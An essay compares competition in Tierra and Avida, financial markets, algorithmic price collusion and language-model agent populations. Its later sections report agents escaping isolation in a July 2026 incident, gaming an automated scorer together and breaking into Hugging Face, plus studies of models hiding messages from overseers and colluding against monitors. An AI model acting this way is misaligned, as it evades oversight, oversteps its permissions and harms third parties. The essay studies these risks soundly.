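In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), the biologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer he built for programs to evolve in. He simulated the computer partly for safety, since programs that mutated in the native code of a real machine might become viruses that were hard to eradicate. Ordinary machine code was also unsuitable because almost any random change breaks it. Tierra's language has only 32 instructions, and a program finds code by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern instead of using an exact address. Ray borrowed both features from molecular biology so that more mutated programs would still work.

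The memory holds 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own block, which other programs can read or run but can't write to. Programs take turns on the processor for a few instructions at a time. To reproduce, a program measures its own length, reserves a second block of that length and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then gets its own turn on the processor.

Tierra changes one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and more rarely makes random changes anywhere in the memory. Once the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts removing programs from the top of a list. New programs join at the bottom, and programs that make errors move up faster, so the reaper tends to remove faulty programs first but eventually removes old ones too.

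Ray wrote a program of 80 instructions, which he called the ancestor, and placed one copy in an empty memory. It needed 839 steps to copy itself for the first time. After about 400,000 steps, its descendants had filled the memory and the reaper had begun killing programs.

### Parasites, and parasites of parasites

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. One arose when a single bit changed. The ancestor marked the start of its copying routine with one pattern and the end of the whole program with another, and the change made the first pattern identical to the second. The altered program therefore measured its length as 45 instructions and copied only those. Its offspring had no copying routine, but they could run the routine of any full-length program within a few hundred instructions of them. This did not directly harm the host, but the parasite was shorter, so where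 conditions favoured small programs it multiplied faster and took up memory that hosts could have used.

The parasites' advantage lasted only while hosts were plentiful. When hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach, so their attempts to copy themselves failed. These errors moved them up the reaper's list, and the hosts recovered. Ray found that the ancestor and this parasite could repeat this cycle indefinitely, much like predators and prey in the Lotka-Volterra equations.

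Some hosts of 79 instructions evolved resistance to the parasite. When Ray placed the parasite between two of these hosts, it multiplied briefly and then disappeared. Resistant hosts could dominate the memory for long periods, but parasites of 51 instructions occasionally overcame their resistance. Ray tested fifteen variants of that length against one resistant host, and only one could persist.

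Other hosts, which Ray called hyper-parasites, exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine kept control and replaced the parasite's record of its own position and length with the hyper-parasite's. From then on, the parasite's processor time went into copying the hyper-parasite. The parasites died out and hyper-parasites took over the whole community. Hyper-parasites could copy themselves without parasites, so a shortage of victims did not limit them, just as a shortage of birds did not limit the treesnake on Guam.

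The new community was genetically uniform. Programs of 61 instructions evolved that could reproduce only next to a similar program, because each relied on its neighbour to pass control back at the right moment. Cheaters of 27 instructions then appeared between the neighbours and captured control as it passed.

### Variety in Tierra

Ray mostly measured variety by program length. After 100 million steps, programs of about a dozen different lengths typically coexisted, though not always the same dozen. A run of 2.56 billion steps produced programs of 1,180 different lengths over its whole course, but only 367 of those lengths ever reached five individuals.

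The longest runs had no built-in advantage for small or large programs. In these runs, programs of 80 to 89 instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps. Programs of 400 to 800 instructions then replaced them within 1 or 2 million steps. Two communities later died out. Their programs had grown about ten times longer while the mutation rate stayed the same, so probably hardly any could still copy themselves accurately.

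To study competition without evolution, Ray switched mutation off and ran pairs of non-parasitic programs against each other. Programs of lengths 79 and 80 settled into a small repeating cycle, and neither disappeared. The length-79 program eliminated the length-93 program after about 6 million steps. It eliminated the length-89 program in less than 1 million, because the length-89 program needed about 40% more steps than normal to copy itself. These results fit competitive exclusion, with the most nearly equal rivals lasting longest. But each trial began with one program of each length, so the trials did not test whether either could recover from being rare.

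In a larger trial, Ray put hosts of 20 different lengths together, and after 30 million steps only the eight shortest lengths remained. When he repeated the trial with one type of parasite added, 16 lengths remained after 35 million steps, including the parasite. He reported only one run of each trial, so the exact numbers mean little. But more lengths survived with the parasite, which agrees with the laboratory cultures in which a protozoan allowed two competing bacteria to coexist.

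Ray also split the ancestor by hand into two programs, each lacking a part that the other had. Neither could reproduce alone, but together they formed a stable pair. He did not know whether such partnerships ever evolved on their own. In a later simulation, described in *Mutualism Promotes Diversity and Stability in a Simple Artificial Ecosystem*, Pachepsky and Taylor found that one or a few types dominated unless the rules allowed different types to stimulate each other's growth.

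### One resource or nine

In Tierra, every program needs the same memory and processor time. Avida, a later system, adds resources by giving programs extra energy for computing logical functions such as NOT and AND. In early experiments, the reward for a function stayed the same however many programs performed it. In 2003, Tim Cooper and Charles Ofria described an arrangement in which programs use up each reward as they collect it, so each function works like a separate food.

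Chow, Wilke and colleagues (2004) used this arrangement with nine functions in *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*. They started each run with a program that could copy itself on a small basic allowance of energy but could not perform any of the functions. The population stayed at 3,000, with each new program replacing a randomly chosen one. There were no parasites and no separate regions. The researchers varied the supply of all nine resources together by a factor of a million across experiments. They counted each cluster of closely related programs in the family tree as one species.

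When the supply never ran short, all the programs in effect shared one niche, and faster copiers took over the population one after another. *Speciation in Digital Organisms* (Chow 2005) used such runs to set its threshold for counting species, choosing one that classed 75% of the runs as having a single species. The result of one species for one niche is therefore partly built into the method, but the family trees also support it, since they show no lasting branches in the environments with the most abundant supply.

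Variety was greatest at intermediate levels of supply. With 10 units of each resource arriving per time step, runs averaged about 3.5 species after 400,000 steps, and continuing to 800,000 did not raise the average. With 100 or 1,000 units, the average was about three. With 0.1 units, it stayed near one because the rewards were too small to make performing the functions worthwhile. At the highest levels, the easiest functions could support the whole population, so the fastest-growing specialist won. Abundance on that scale made coexistence harder in Avida because it removed the penalty for doing what the other programs did.

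No run produced more than six species, although nine resources could in principle support nine specialists. Chow explained that most species used several resources and often shared the easy ones, which left fewer openings for newcomers. Occasionally a new species displaced two existing ones. Resources can also multiply if one program's output is another's food. *Productivity and diversity in a cross-feeding population of digital organisms* (2010) reports a large variety of species in such a system.

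Chow and colleagues tested the stability of one six-species community. With mutation switched off, they introduced each species in small numbers into a population of the other five. All six species increased, and every trial ended with the same proportions. The community therefore met the invasion criterion, a test that had not been applied to Ray's pairs of similar lengths.

Chow also ran 350 trials in which a species from one evolved community entered another. The newcomer died out, joined the residents, or replaced one of them, but it never eliminated more than one. The resident it replaced tended to be the one that used resources most similarly. Unlike the treesnake, these newcomers competed with the residents but did not eat them.

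Switching mutation off leaves out the slow changes that matter most over long periods. *Evolved digital ecosystems*, which followed Avida communities over thousands of generations with evolution running, found no significant loss of diversity. However, *Evolving ecosystems can change more than previously thought* (2013), a summary of that work, reports that the communities' species changed drastically between 500,000 and 1 million steps. A community can therefore remain diverse while its original members disappear, so lasting diversity would not guarantee that people survive.

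### A narrow range between two kinds of winter

*Competitive Exclusion in an Artificial Foraging Ecosystem* (Stevenson, 2022) tested Hutchinson's idea that changing conditions can prevent one species from displacing another. Its simulated foragers move around a grid of 2,500 cells, eat a single resource that grows back, and die if they cannot get enough food. The two species differ only in how likely they are to breed. In constant conditions, a species with a 1 in 10 chance of breeding displaced one with a 1 in 80 chance every time, after an average of 654 generations.

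Seasons allowed both species to last. The slow breeders entered winter with stored food, while the fast breeders had little but could recover quickly from a few survivors. In one version of winter, no cell held enough food to keep a forager alive for a generation. If the invading species bred very fast, it stripped the landscape and both species died in the first winter. If it bred somewhat more slowly, both could survive. At a still lower breeding rate, the invaders survived the winters well enough to drive out the residents.

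Even within this narrow range, the outcome depended heavily on chance. In ten runs from the middle of the range, both species survived together for an average of 310,000 generations, but the variation between runs was as large as the average, and in one run both were still alive after a million. Under a milder winter, in which food only grew back more slowly, one resident population fell to a single individual around generation 50,000 but survived for more than 100,000 generations after that.

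These pairs do not fully meet the invasion criterion. A resident population of 100 fast breeders ate so much that it could not survive the first winter, so Stevenson could not test whether slow breeders would invade it. He also found signs that the fast breeders needed the slow ones. On its own, the fast-breeding species with a 1 in 10 chance of breeding died out in all 110 runs, after 35,000 generations on average. Stevenson suggests that in the run that lasted a million generations, the slow breeders saved the fast ones by taking up space, which limited the fast breeders' growth. The comparison is not exact, though, because the fast breeders in that run had a 1 in 12 chance of breeding.

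### Programs without a designed ancestor

Ray and the Avida researchers began with a human-written program that copied itself, whereas Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues began with random programs in *Computational Life* (2024). In their main experiment, the computer repeatedly joins two short strings of code, runs them as a single program that can rewrite itself, and separates them again. Although nothing in the set-up rewards copying, self-copying programs tended to appear, in several programming languages and even without random mutation, and more complex behaviour followed.

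It is less clear how much the interactions help the first copier appear. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) notes that John Koza had already found self-copying programs by random search. *BFF* (2026), a follow-up to the 2024 work, thanks Vassilis Papadopoulos for pointing out how quickly such programs can be found at random. These experiments are more about how copying begins than whether different copiers can coexist for long. They also use very short programs, so they give no reason to expect an advanced AI system, with its billions of trained weights, to form by accident.

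In *Digital Red Queen* (2026), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues had a language model write programs for Core War, a game from the 1980s in which programs fight for control of a shared memory. In each round, the model had to produce a program that could beat the winners of all earlier rounds. Over many rounds, the winners became better against human-written programs that had not been used in their evolution, and winners from separate runs came to behave more alike. But winners from separate runs did not have to coexist, and the algorithm kept earlier winners as opponents whether or not they could have survived by themselves, so these results do not show that one best type would eventually exclude the others.

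### What the programs could not do

Core War programs can overwrite one another, but Tierra's memory protection prevents this. That is one reason Tierra's parasites could live with their hosts, since a parasite could use a host's code but not destroy it. Tierra also limits each program to two blocks of memory and sets its share of processor time. Avida supplies each resource at a constant rate. Variety lasted where programs divided up the resources or where parasites held back the common type, but always under rules that no program could break. An AI system that could seize computing power, or stop people from shutting it down, would not be subject to such rules.

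These programs also could not plan or bargain. A parasite multiplied until its hosts ran out, because its 45 instructions gave it no way to foresee the shortage. Learning alone may not change this. *A Study of AI Population Dynamics with Million-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) simulated predators that learned by trial and error how to hunt, alone or in groups. The numbers of predators and prey still rose and fell much as in the Lotka–Volterra equations. But unlike people managing livestock and fish, these predators could not breed prey, store them or agree on a limit to hunting.

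The simulated worlds were also very simple. *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007) notes that growth in program length in Tierra, and in complexity in single-niche Avida, eventually levelled off. One explanation it cites for Tierra is that the environment was not rich enough. This simplicity probably favoured coexistence in one respect, because an Avida program could not trade a surplus of one resource for another, so success at one function did not help it obtain the resources for other functions. In an economy, a firm that earns money in one business can use it to buy land, electricity or chips, and so compete for resources it did not previously depend on.

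## Trading programs in financial markets

Profits from one trade in a financial market can fund any other trade. Programs and people have traded side by side for decades, and either can lose everything. Markets are therefore a closer test than Tierra or Avida of how machines and people might share an environment, though people still write the rules.

### Capital as population

The physicist J. Doyne Farmer proposed in *Market force, ecology and evolution* (2002) treating a trading strategy as a species and the capital invested in it as its population. A strategy is a rule for deciding when to buy and sell, and its capital grows when investors reinvest its profits or add new money. But buying pushes a price up and selling pushes it down, so a strategy gets worse prices as more money follows it. *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008) explains that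 this limits how much capital any strategy can support, and that capital flows between strategies then follow equations like those of Lotka and Volterra.

Suppose one strategy buys underpriced shares from hurried sellers. It earns 12% a year when almost nobody else uses it, and one percentage point less for every 10% of the market's capital that follows it. The only other strategy holds shares in every company and always earns 6%.

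| Share of capital in bargain hunting | Return from bargain hunting | Return from holding everything |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 6% |
| 40% | 8% | 6% |
| 60% | 6% | 6% |
| 90% | 3% | 6% |

Bargain hunting's share of the capital grows when it is below 60% and shrinks when it is above. Each strategy does better than the other when it is rare, so both persist. The change is slow. If investors reinvest all profits, bargain hunting takes more than 80 years to go from 10% of the capital to 50%. If two programs hunted exactly the same bargains, their combined capital would set the return for both, and the one with lower costs would gain share every year through competitive exclusion, as in Gause's tubes.

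*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* (Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer, 2020) simulated a market with three strategies. Value investors bought when the price was below their estimate of what future dividends were worth, trend followers bought when the price had been rising, and noise traders bought and sold mostly at random. On average, most starting mixtures moved towards a balance with about 43% of the wealth in noise trading, 34% in value investing and 23% in trend following. Near that balance, each strategy earned less as it grew and more as the others grew, a pattern that stabilises coexistence in ecology. However, a market made up almost entirely of noise traders moved towards losing at least one strategy.

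In individual runs, the shares were often more than 20% away from the balance after 200 simulated years, because luck makes it hard to tell which strategy is better. Investors often compare strategies by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return divided by how much it varies. Detecting a difference ΔS between two yearly Sharpe ratios takes roughly (s/ΔS)² years, where s is the number of standard deviations of confidence required. Detecting a difference of 0.1 with two standard deviations of confidence would take about (2/0.1)² = 400 years. An inferior strategy could therefore last for centuries without being stable in the ecological sense.

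The three strategies could also persist while prices swung widely. In a typical 200-year run, their wealth explained 79% of the variation in the size of price swings. The largest swings came when value investors had just lost a lot of money and trend followers were still rich.

This model doesn't distinguish between people and programs that use the same strategy. If programs replaced all human value investors, value investing's share of the capital could stay the same. People might remain in the market as customers. Farmer described how money flows to successful speculators from people who use markets for other purposes, such as saving for retirement. These people can keep losing a little to the speculators because they earn wages outside the market.

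### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The main US share indices were already down more than 4% on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. They then fell a further 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Staff of the SEC and another US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated the fall and traced it to the E-mini, a contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

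*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes the inquiry's timeline. At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold faster when other traders bought and sold more. At first, other buyers and high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a minute, absorbed some of the sales. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts.

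The high-frequency traders then began passing contracts rapidly to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the inquiry's finding that, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, these traders accounted for over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Volume rose although hardly anyone wanted to keep the contracts, and the selling program used volume as its guide. By 2:45:28, the buy orders waiting in the market had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

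At that moment the exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could place, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through until an auction set a new starting price. The price then steadied and began to recover. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause let buyers return. The company has an interest in crediting its own system, but the timing of the recovery supports its explanation.

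The pause did not stop trading in individual shares, some of which kept falling. Many small investors had left standing instructions to sell if a price dropped far enough, and these orders met few buyers. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most securities were back near their normal prices by 3:08.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined more than 15,000 trading accounts and classed 16 of them as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounts handled about a third of the volume in the three days before the crash, but together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. The statistical pattern of their trading did not change as prices fell, although shortly before the pause they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts they had bought earlier. In a 2014 version of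 the study, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. The role of the large seller is also disputed. The data company Nanex argued that the seller's program never sent orders designed to trade immediately, but another study found that half of the program's sell orders were market orders, which are designed to do so.

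If fast programs behaved much as usual, testing each one separately would probably not have revealed the danger. The pause worked without anyone having to understand what was happening, because people had written the rule in advance. It also helped that the E-mini trades on only one platform, so no program could keep trading it elsewhere. AI systems that compete across many markets and countries would be much harder to pause all at once.

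### Price jumps too fast for people

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched US share prices from 2006 to 2011 for much shorter disturbances. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times in a row, falling more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds, and a spike when it rose by the same criteria. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, more than ten per trading day. They estimated that even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to notice that her king is in danger, so many of these events were over before anyone could react.

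The sizes of events lasting longer than about a second followed a power law, but the pattern broke down when the researchers included shorter events. They took this as a sign that people influence prices at longer timescales, while machines alone set them at shorter ones.

Johnson and colleagues' explanation was crowding, in which many traders use the same strategy and so tend to buy or sell together. In their model, each trader looks at whether the price rose or fell in each of the last m movements, and there are 2^(m+1) different strategies for acting on this information. If traders remember three movements, there are 16 strategies, so about six in a group of 100 traders share each one. If they remember nine, there are 1,024 strategies and few traders share one. Johnson and colleagues argued that very fast programs have to be simple and use little memory, which makes crowding likely. With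 crowding, price swings grow in proportion to the number of traders, whereas without it they grow only with the square root of that number. Adding traders with randomly chosen strategies made the swings somewhat smaller, and adding traders who did the opposite of the crowd reduced them much more.

The price data did not show who made each trade, so the link to machines is inferred from timing. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared such jumps in different years and found that the main factor was liquidity, meaning how easily shares can be traded without moving the price. This resembles the flash crash, when buy orders ran out, but it does not rule out crowding as a cause. The market kept operating through thousands of these jumps.

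### Steady prices that cost people money

Programs can also leave people worse off when prices are calm. Two sellers earn more if both keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the other. Human cartels usually prevent undercutting through a secret agreement. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Calvano and colleagues (2020) in which pricing programs kept prices above the competitive level without communicating. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how well each action pays off in each situation. They mostly chose the action with the best estimate and sometimes tried one at random. If one program cut its price, the others punished it, although nobody had programmed them to do so.

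One doubt was whether programs would take too long to learn to collude for it to matter. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, tested a newer learning method in a market with two identical sellers and found that it could reach a collusive outcome within 50,000 rounds. That is about five weeks if prices change every minute, but 137 years if they change once a day. In 36% of the simulations, the programs learned punishments that made a one-round price cut unprofitable. High prices in the other runs would be less secure, because a seller could gain by undercutting.

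In financial markets, the equivalent of charging a high price is trading less on the information you have. Suppose two programs have information showing that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and every thousand shares either one buys raises the price both pay by $1. If each buys 2,500 shares, the price reaches $105 and each makes $12,500. If one buys 3,750 instead, it makes about $14,060, while the other's profit falls to about $9,380. If both compete fully, each buys about 3,330 shares, the price reaches $106.67, and each makes about $11,110. Both programs make more by holding back than by competing fully, but the people selling to them get $1.67 less per share, and the price stays further from the true value.

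Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, let Q-learning programs trade in a simulated market and found two ways in which the programs came to hold back from aggressive trading. The first arose when there was little random trading and many investors paid little attention to new information. The programs then learned to watch the price, and a large unexpected move set off aggressive trading that cut everyone's profits, which gave each program a reason to hold back. The programs' extra profits came mainly from the inattentive investors.

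Under other conditions, the programs held back because of a flaw in how they learned. Aggressive trading brings larger gains and larger losses than cautious trading. After a large unlucky loss, a program tended to stop trading aggressively, so it rarely got the results that would have corrected its low estimate of the strategy. The effect of a lucky gain faded sooner, because the program kept trading aggressively and later results brought its estimate back down. All the programs became too cautious in the same way, and noise traders lost money as a result. Programs that discounted past results faster made larger collusive profits.

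Such an arrangement can last even when better algorithms are available. When Dou and colleagues let the programs choose how advanced their own learning would be, they could still settle on less advanced versions. A better algorithm would have brought its owner only a temporary gain, because the others would have upgraded too, until nobody earned much.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the columnist Aaron Brown (2025) objects to the word "collusion", asking how there can be a secret agreement without any agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. His objection matters a great deal for whether a court could punish anyone, but less for whether people can live well alongside such programs, since savers lose the same money either way.

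It is harder to say how common this is outside simulations. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that many Amazon sellers already use programs to reset their prices, and Dou and colleagues cite field evidence from Assad and colleagues (2023) that pricing algorithms can raise prices. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) notes that most experiments use nearly identical programs in very simple markets, whereas real firms use different models and have different information. Dou and colleagues also gave all their traders the same algorithm and settings in the main experiments. They say this helps collusion but is not essential to it. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) says that older learning programs may need long training and competitors may be able to exploit them, while agents built on language models can work from written instructions.

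A trading halt would not help here, because it responds to sudden price moves and collusive prices can be steady. People would need rules that make collusion less profitable. Dou and colleagues cite simulations by the economists Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) in which an online marketplace could benefit its customers by changing its design. To do so, it might have to treat sellers differently based on their past behavior.

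## Populations of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads a description of its situation, chooses an action, receives the result and repeats the process. Pricing and trading programs mostly affect one another through prices, but language-model agents can also make plans and write to other agents, which may run on the same model or a different one.

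Biology suggests reasons for such copies both to compete and to cooperate. They need the same things in the same way, so they should compete as strongly as possible for anything scarce. But close relatives can also form a colony, as ants do, in which some members give up reproducing to help the others. The evidence so far suggests that how the agents behave depends largely on whether one agent's gain uses up something the others need.

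### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit security flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but some found a way to communicate and went on to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined how the agents had worked together. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

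About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board in about five days. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The board began when one agent decided that its task was impossible and asked the others for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Some tasks were in fact impossible, though unintentionally, and agents with different tasks began working together to trick the automated scorer into passing them.

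The attack grew out of this project. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 cited access to the scorer or information about it as a reason, and 21 cited helping their peers or the group. An AI system sorted these reasons, and the investigators did not have time to check its work in detail.

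In some ways the agents behaved like a colony. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a larger computing budget, which then gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Recruiters looked for volunteers to run experiments that could ruin the volunteer's own task but would help the others learn about the scorer. The investigators noticed no free-riding, in which an agent uses the group's work while steering others towards jobs that help only itself. The agents rarely traded favours explicitly.

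However, the volunteers often sacrificed little. Many had almost used up their computing budgets, or believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an answer they were not supposed to have. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting its work, because it judged the risk to its task too great.

Agents also lost little by sharing information. They were not competing for a limited number of passes, so a trick that worked for one could help all of them. Conflicts arose over things that only one agent could control at a time. The agents invented rules for claiming shared files and asking others to wait, but some broke these rules, and one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could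 check who had written their messages.

Few agents broke with the group. One considered the attack malicious and refused to join. Another, which was probably taking part in the attack, vetoed a plan to email a real researcher under false pretences. A search of the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, but none that did. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". The agents' cooperation helped make the incident dangerous to people.

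The incident provides little evidence about how different models get along in equal numbers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to one internal research model. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

### When the shared resource can run out

Controlled experiments have tested agents on resources that they can take from one another. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes GovSim, an early test from 2024 in which most groups of agents failed to preserve a renewable resource they had to manage.

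Agents can do better when they have equal power and the rules are simple. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents take money from a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to a maximum of $120. They can take $60 a round between them, or $15 each, without shrinking the pool. If each takes $20, the remaining $40 doubles to $80, and the safe amount for the next round falls to $10 each. Agents with equal power kept the pool near its maximum, but when some had more power than others, the pool collapsed earlier and more often.

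In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) set a harder test by having eight recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, play two games with hidden rules. Each team had five agents running the same model. The agents could not talk to one another, but each kept notes on what it had learned. A team played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map, and the researchers repeated this with three different maps and sets of rules for each game.

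In the first game, agents pick apples in an orchard. A picked apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby, and it grows back faster if there are more of them. Every team stripped the orchard before the end of every trial. Claude Opus 5.5 teams made it last much longer than other teams did by waiting for apples to grow back, but they did best in the second trial and then got worse. From the third trial on, almost all the Claude agents concluded that waiting was not worthwhile because their teammates would take the apples anyway. Those teammates were copies of the same model, so each agent was responding to behaviour much like its own.

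The second game requires agents to clean a river before apples can grow. Cleaning benefits everyone but takes time that an agent could spend picking apples. The researchers measured how widely a team shared the work with the formula 1/Σs², where s is each agent's share of the cleaning. If all five agents do a fifth each, the result is 5. If one does 60% and the others 10% each, it is 1/(0.36 + 4 × 0.01) = 2.5. For nearly every model, this number fell over the trials. Some teams divided up the jobs and kept the river clean, but others cleaned less overall and earned less.

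Guo and colleagues also formed mixed teams with one agent from each of five models. In the river game, the Claude agent kept cleaning while two of the others almost stopped. The mixed team collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's, but the Claude agent earned far less than it had on a team of its own copies. In the orchard, the mixed team ran out of apples as quickly as the weaker single-model teams. The Claude agent soon stopped leaving apples to regrow, writing in its notes that others would take most of them.

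The mixed teams come close to testing whether a cooperative type can do well when it is rare. A single cooperative agent could keep the river clean, to its own disadvantage, but could not save the orchard. This was not a full invasion test, because nobody changed the number of copies of each agent according to how well it did.

Mixed groups sometimes do better than uniform ones. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) describes groups of agents that started with altruistic instructions, selfish instructions, or a mix of the two. Most populations in preliminary runs collapsed within about 50 rounds, so the researchers stopped each later run at that point. They ran ten trials for each set of conditions. Altruistic groups did best where the resource grew back slowly, while mixed groups did better where it grew back quickly. The mixed groups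 combined agents with different instructions, not models from different companies.

### Fifteen days in simulated towns

An orchard can fail simply because agents pick too fast. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) studied agents that also had to govern themselves. Their company, Emergence AI, ran five simulated towns for up to 15 days, with the same roles and starting conditions in each. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth used a mixture. The agents had more than 120 tools, could propose laws, and had to obtain resources to keep functioning. Proposals passed with 70% of the votes and could create or remove agents.

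| Town | What happened |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All ten agents survived, with no crimes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 crimes in 15 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 crimes before the town collapsed after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | Two crimes, but all the agents died within seven days |
| Mixed | 352 crimes, and seven agents died |

The figures for the single-model towns come from Emergence AI's *Emergence World* web page and Fortune (2026). Those for the mixed town come from alphai.cz (2026), a blog that read them from the company's chart. The GPT-5-mini agents died from failing to do what they needed to survive, not from violence like that in the Grok town, so a low crime rate did not mean that a society would last.

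Claude agents committed crimes in the mixed town but not in their own. Akkil and colleagues concluded that an agent's behaviour depends partly on the population around it, so testing a model alone can miss problems. The Claude agent in the orchard also changed its behaviour when its companions changed. But the company ran each town only once, so chance may explain some of the differences. The agents received live news and weather, which makes the experiment hard to repeat exactly.

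### How people select among agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways agents acquire their traits. Training adjusts one model towards an objective, a process the paper compares to the development of a single organism. Developers, users and regulators then influence which models are copied, used or banned, much as evolution determines which organisms survive and reproduce.

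Developers, users and regulators may select for different traits. A developer may drop a model that causes trouble, a user may choose whichever agent gets the best deal, and a regulator may ban one that harms other people. In the river game, a user who looked only at each agent's own apples would see that an agent collects fewer when it cleans, but not that its cleaning helps the team.

Judging agents by how far they beat their rivals can reward choices that leave both worse off. Suppose an agent can either earn 10 points for itself and 10 for a rival, or earn 8 for itself and 3 for the rival. The first choice gives it a higher score, but the second is better if people judge it by its lead, because it wins by 5 points instead of tying. Hammond and colleagues warn that this kind of selection could favour aggression, deception and spite, even if nobody wants agents with those traits.

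Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents could inherit successful strategies from earlier generations. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout. GPT-4 groups began at about 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%. These models are now old, but the experiment suggests that the same selection process can have different results depending on a model's starting tendencies.

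Developers can also encourage behaviour they never intended. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May. If agents that used the boards scored higher, training would have reinforced the habit, but the investigators did not examine whether this happened. After the incident, OpenAI planned changes to training and alignment testing, so it is also selecting against such behaviour in later models.

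### Why copies may collude or fail together

Hammond and colleagues use "collusion" to mean unwanted cooperation between AI systems, of which price-fixing is only one example. Many proposals for making AI safe rely on one system to check another, and these could fail if the two collude. In a 2024 experiment by Motwani and others, one model tried to hide a message in ordinary text so that another model could read it but an equally capable overseer would not notice. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%. Success rates rose when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked.

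Copies of one model share much of their background knowledge. In the July incident, agents often understood messages that seemed too short for an outsider to follow. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be because the agents were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Copies may also act alike without communicating, since the same model is likely to make similar choices in similar situations. But similarity does not guarantee cooperation. The Claude copies in the orchard all decided to stop waiting, which hurt all of them.

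Copies can also share a mistake. Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few models, so a flaw in one model could affect many agents at once. All the agents in the GPT-5-mini town neglected their own survival. In the July incident, the agents worked out early on how to generate the answers to their tasks, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this nonexistent check when they could have submitted the answers.

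Communication between agents can spread a failure further. Hammond and colleagues cite a study by Gu and others in which one malicious image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. The number of steps needed grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, 20 steps would reach a million.

One remedy is to use a greater variety of models, so that a single flaw is less likely to disable every agent and unaffected rivals might take over from those that fail. But the orchard and the mixed town suggest that variety can make cooperation harder, so there may be a tradeoff between making agents reliable and keeping them peaceful.

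### Short runs and borrowed computers

None of these populations ran long enough to test coexistence over centuries. The message-board study covered less than a week of activity, the towns ran for at most 15 days, and many of the games lasted 50 rounds or fewer. A fixed end also changes what counts as success. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 20-round game in which players do best as a group if they preserve the resource for 19 rounds and use it all in the last. A population that had to last indefinitely could not use up its resource this way.

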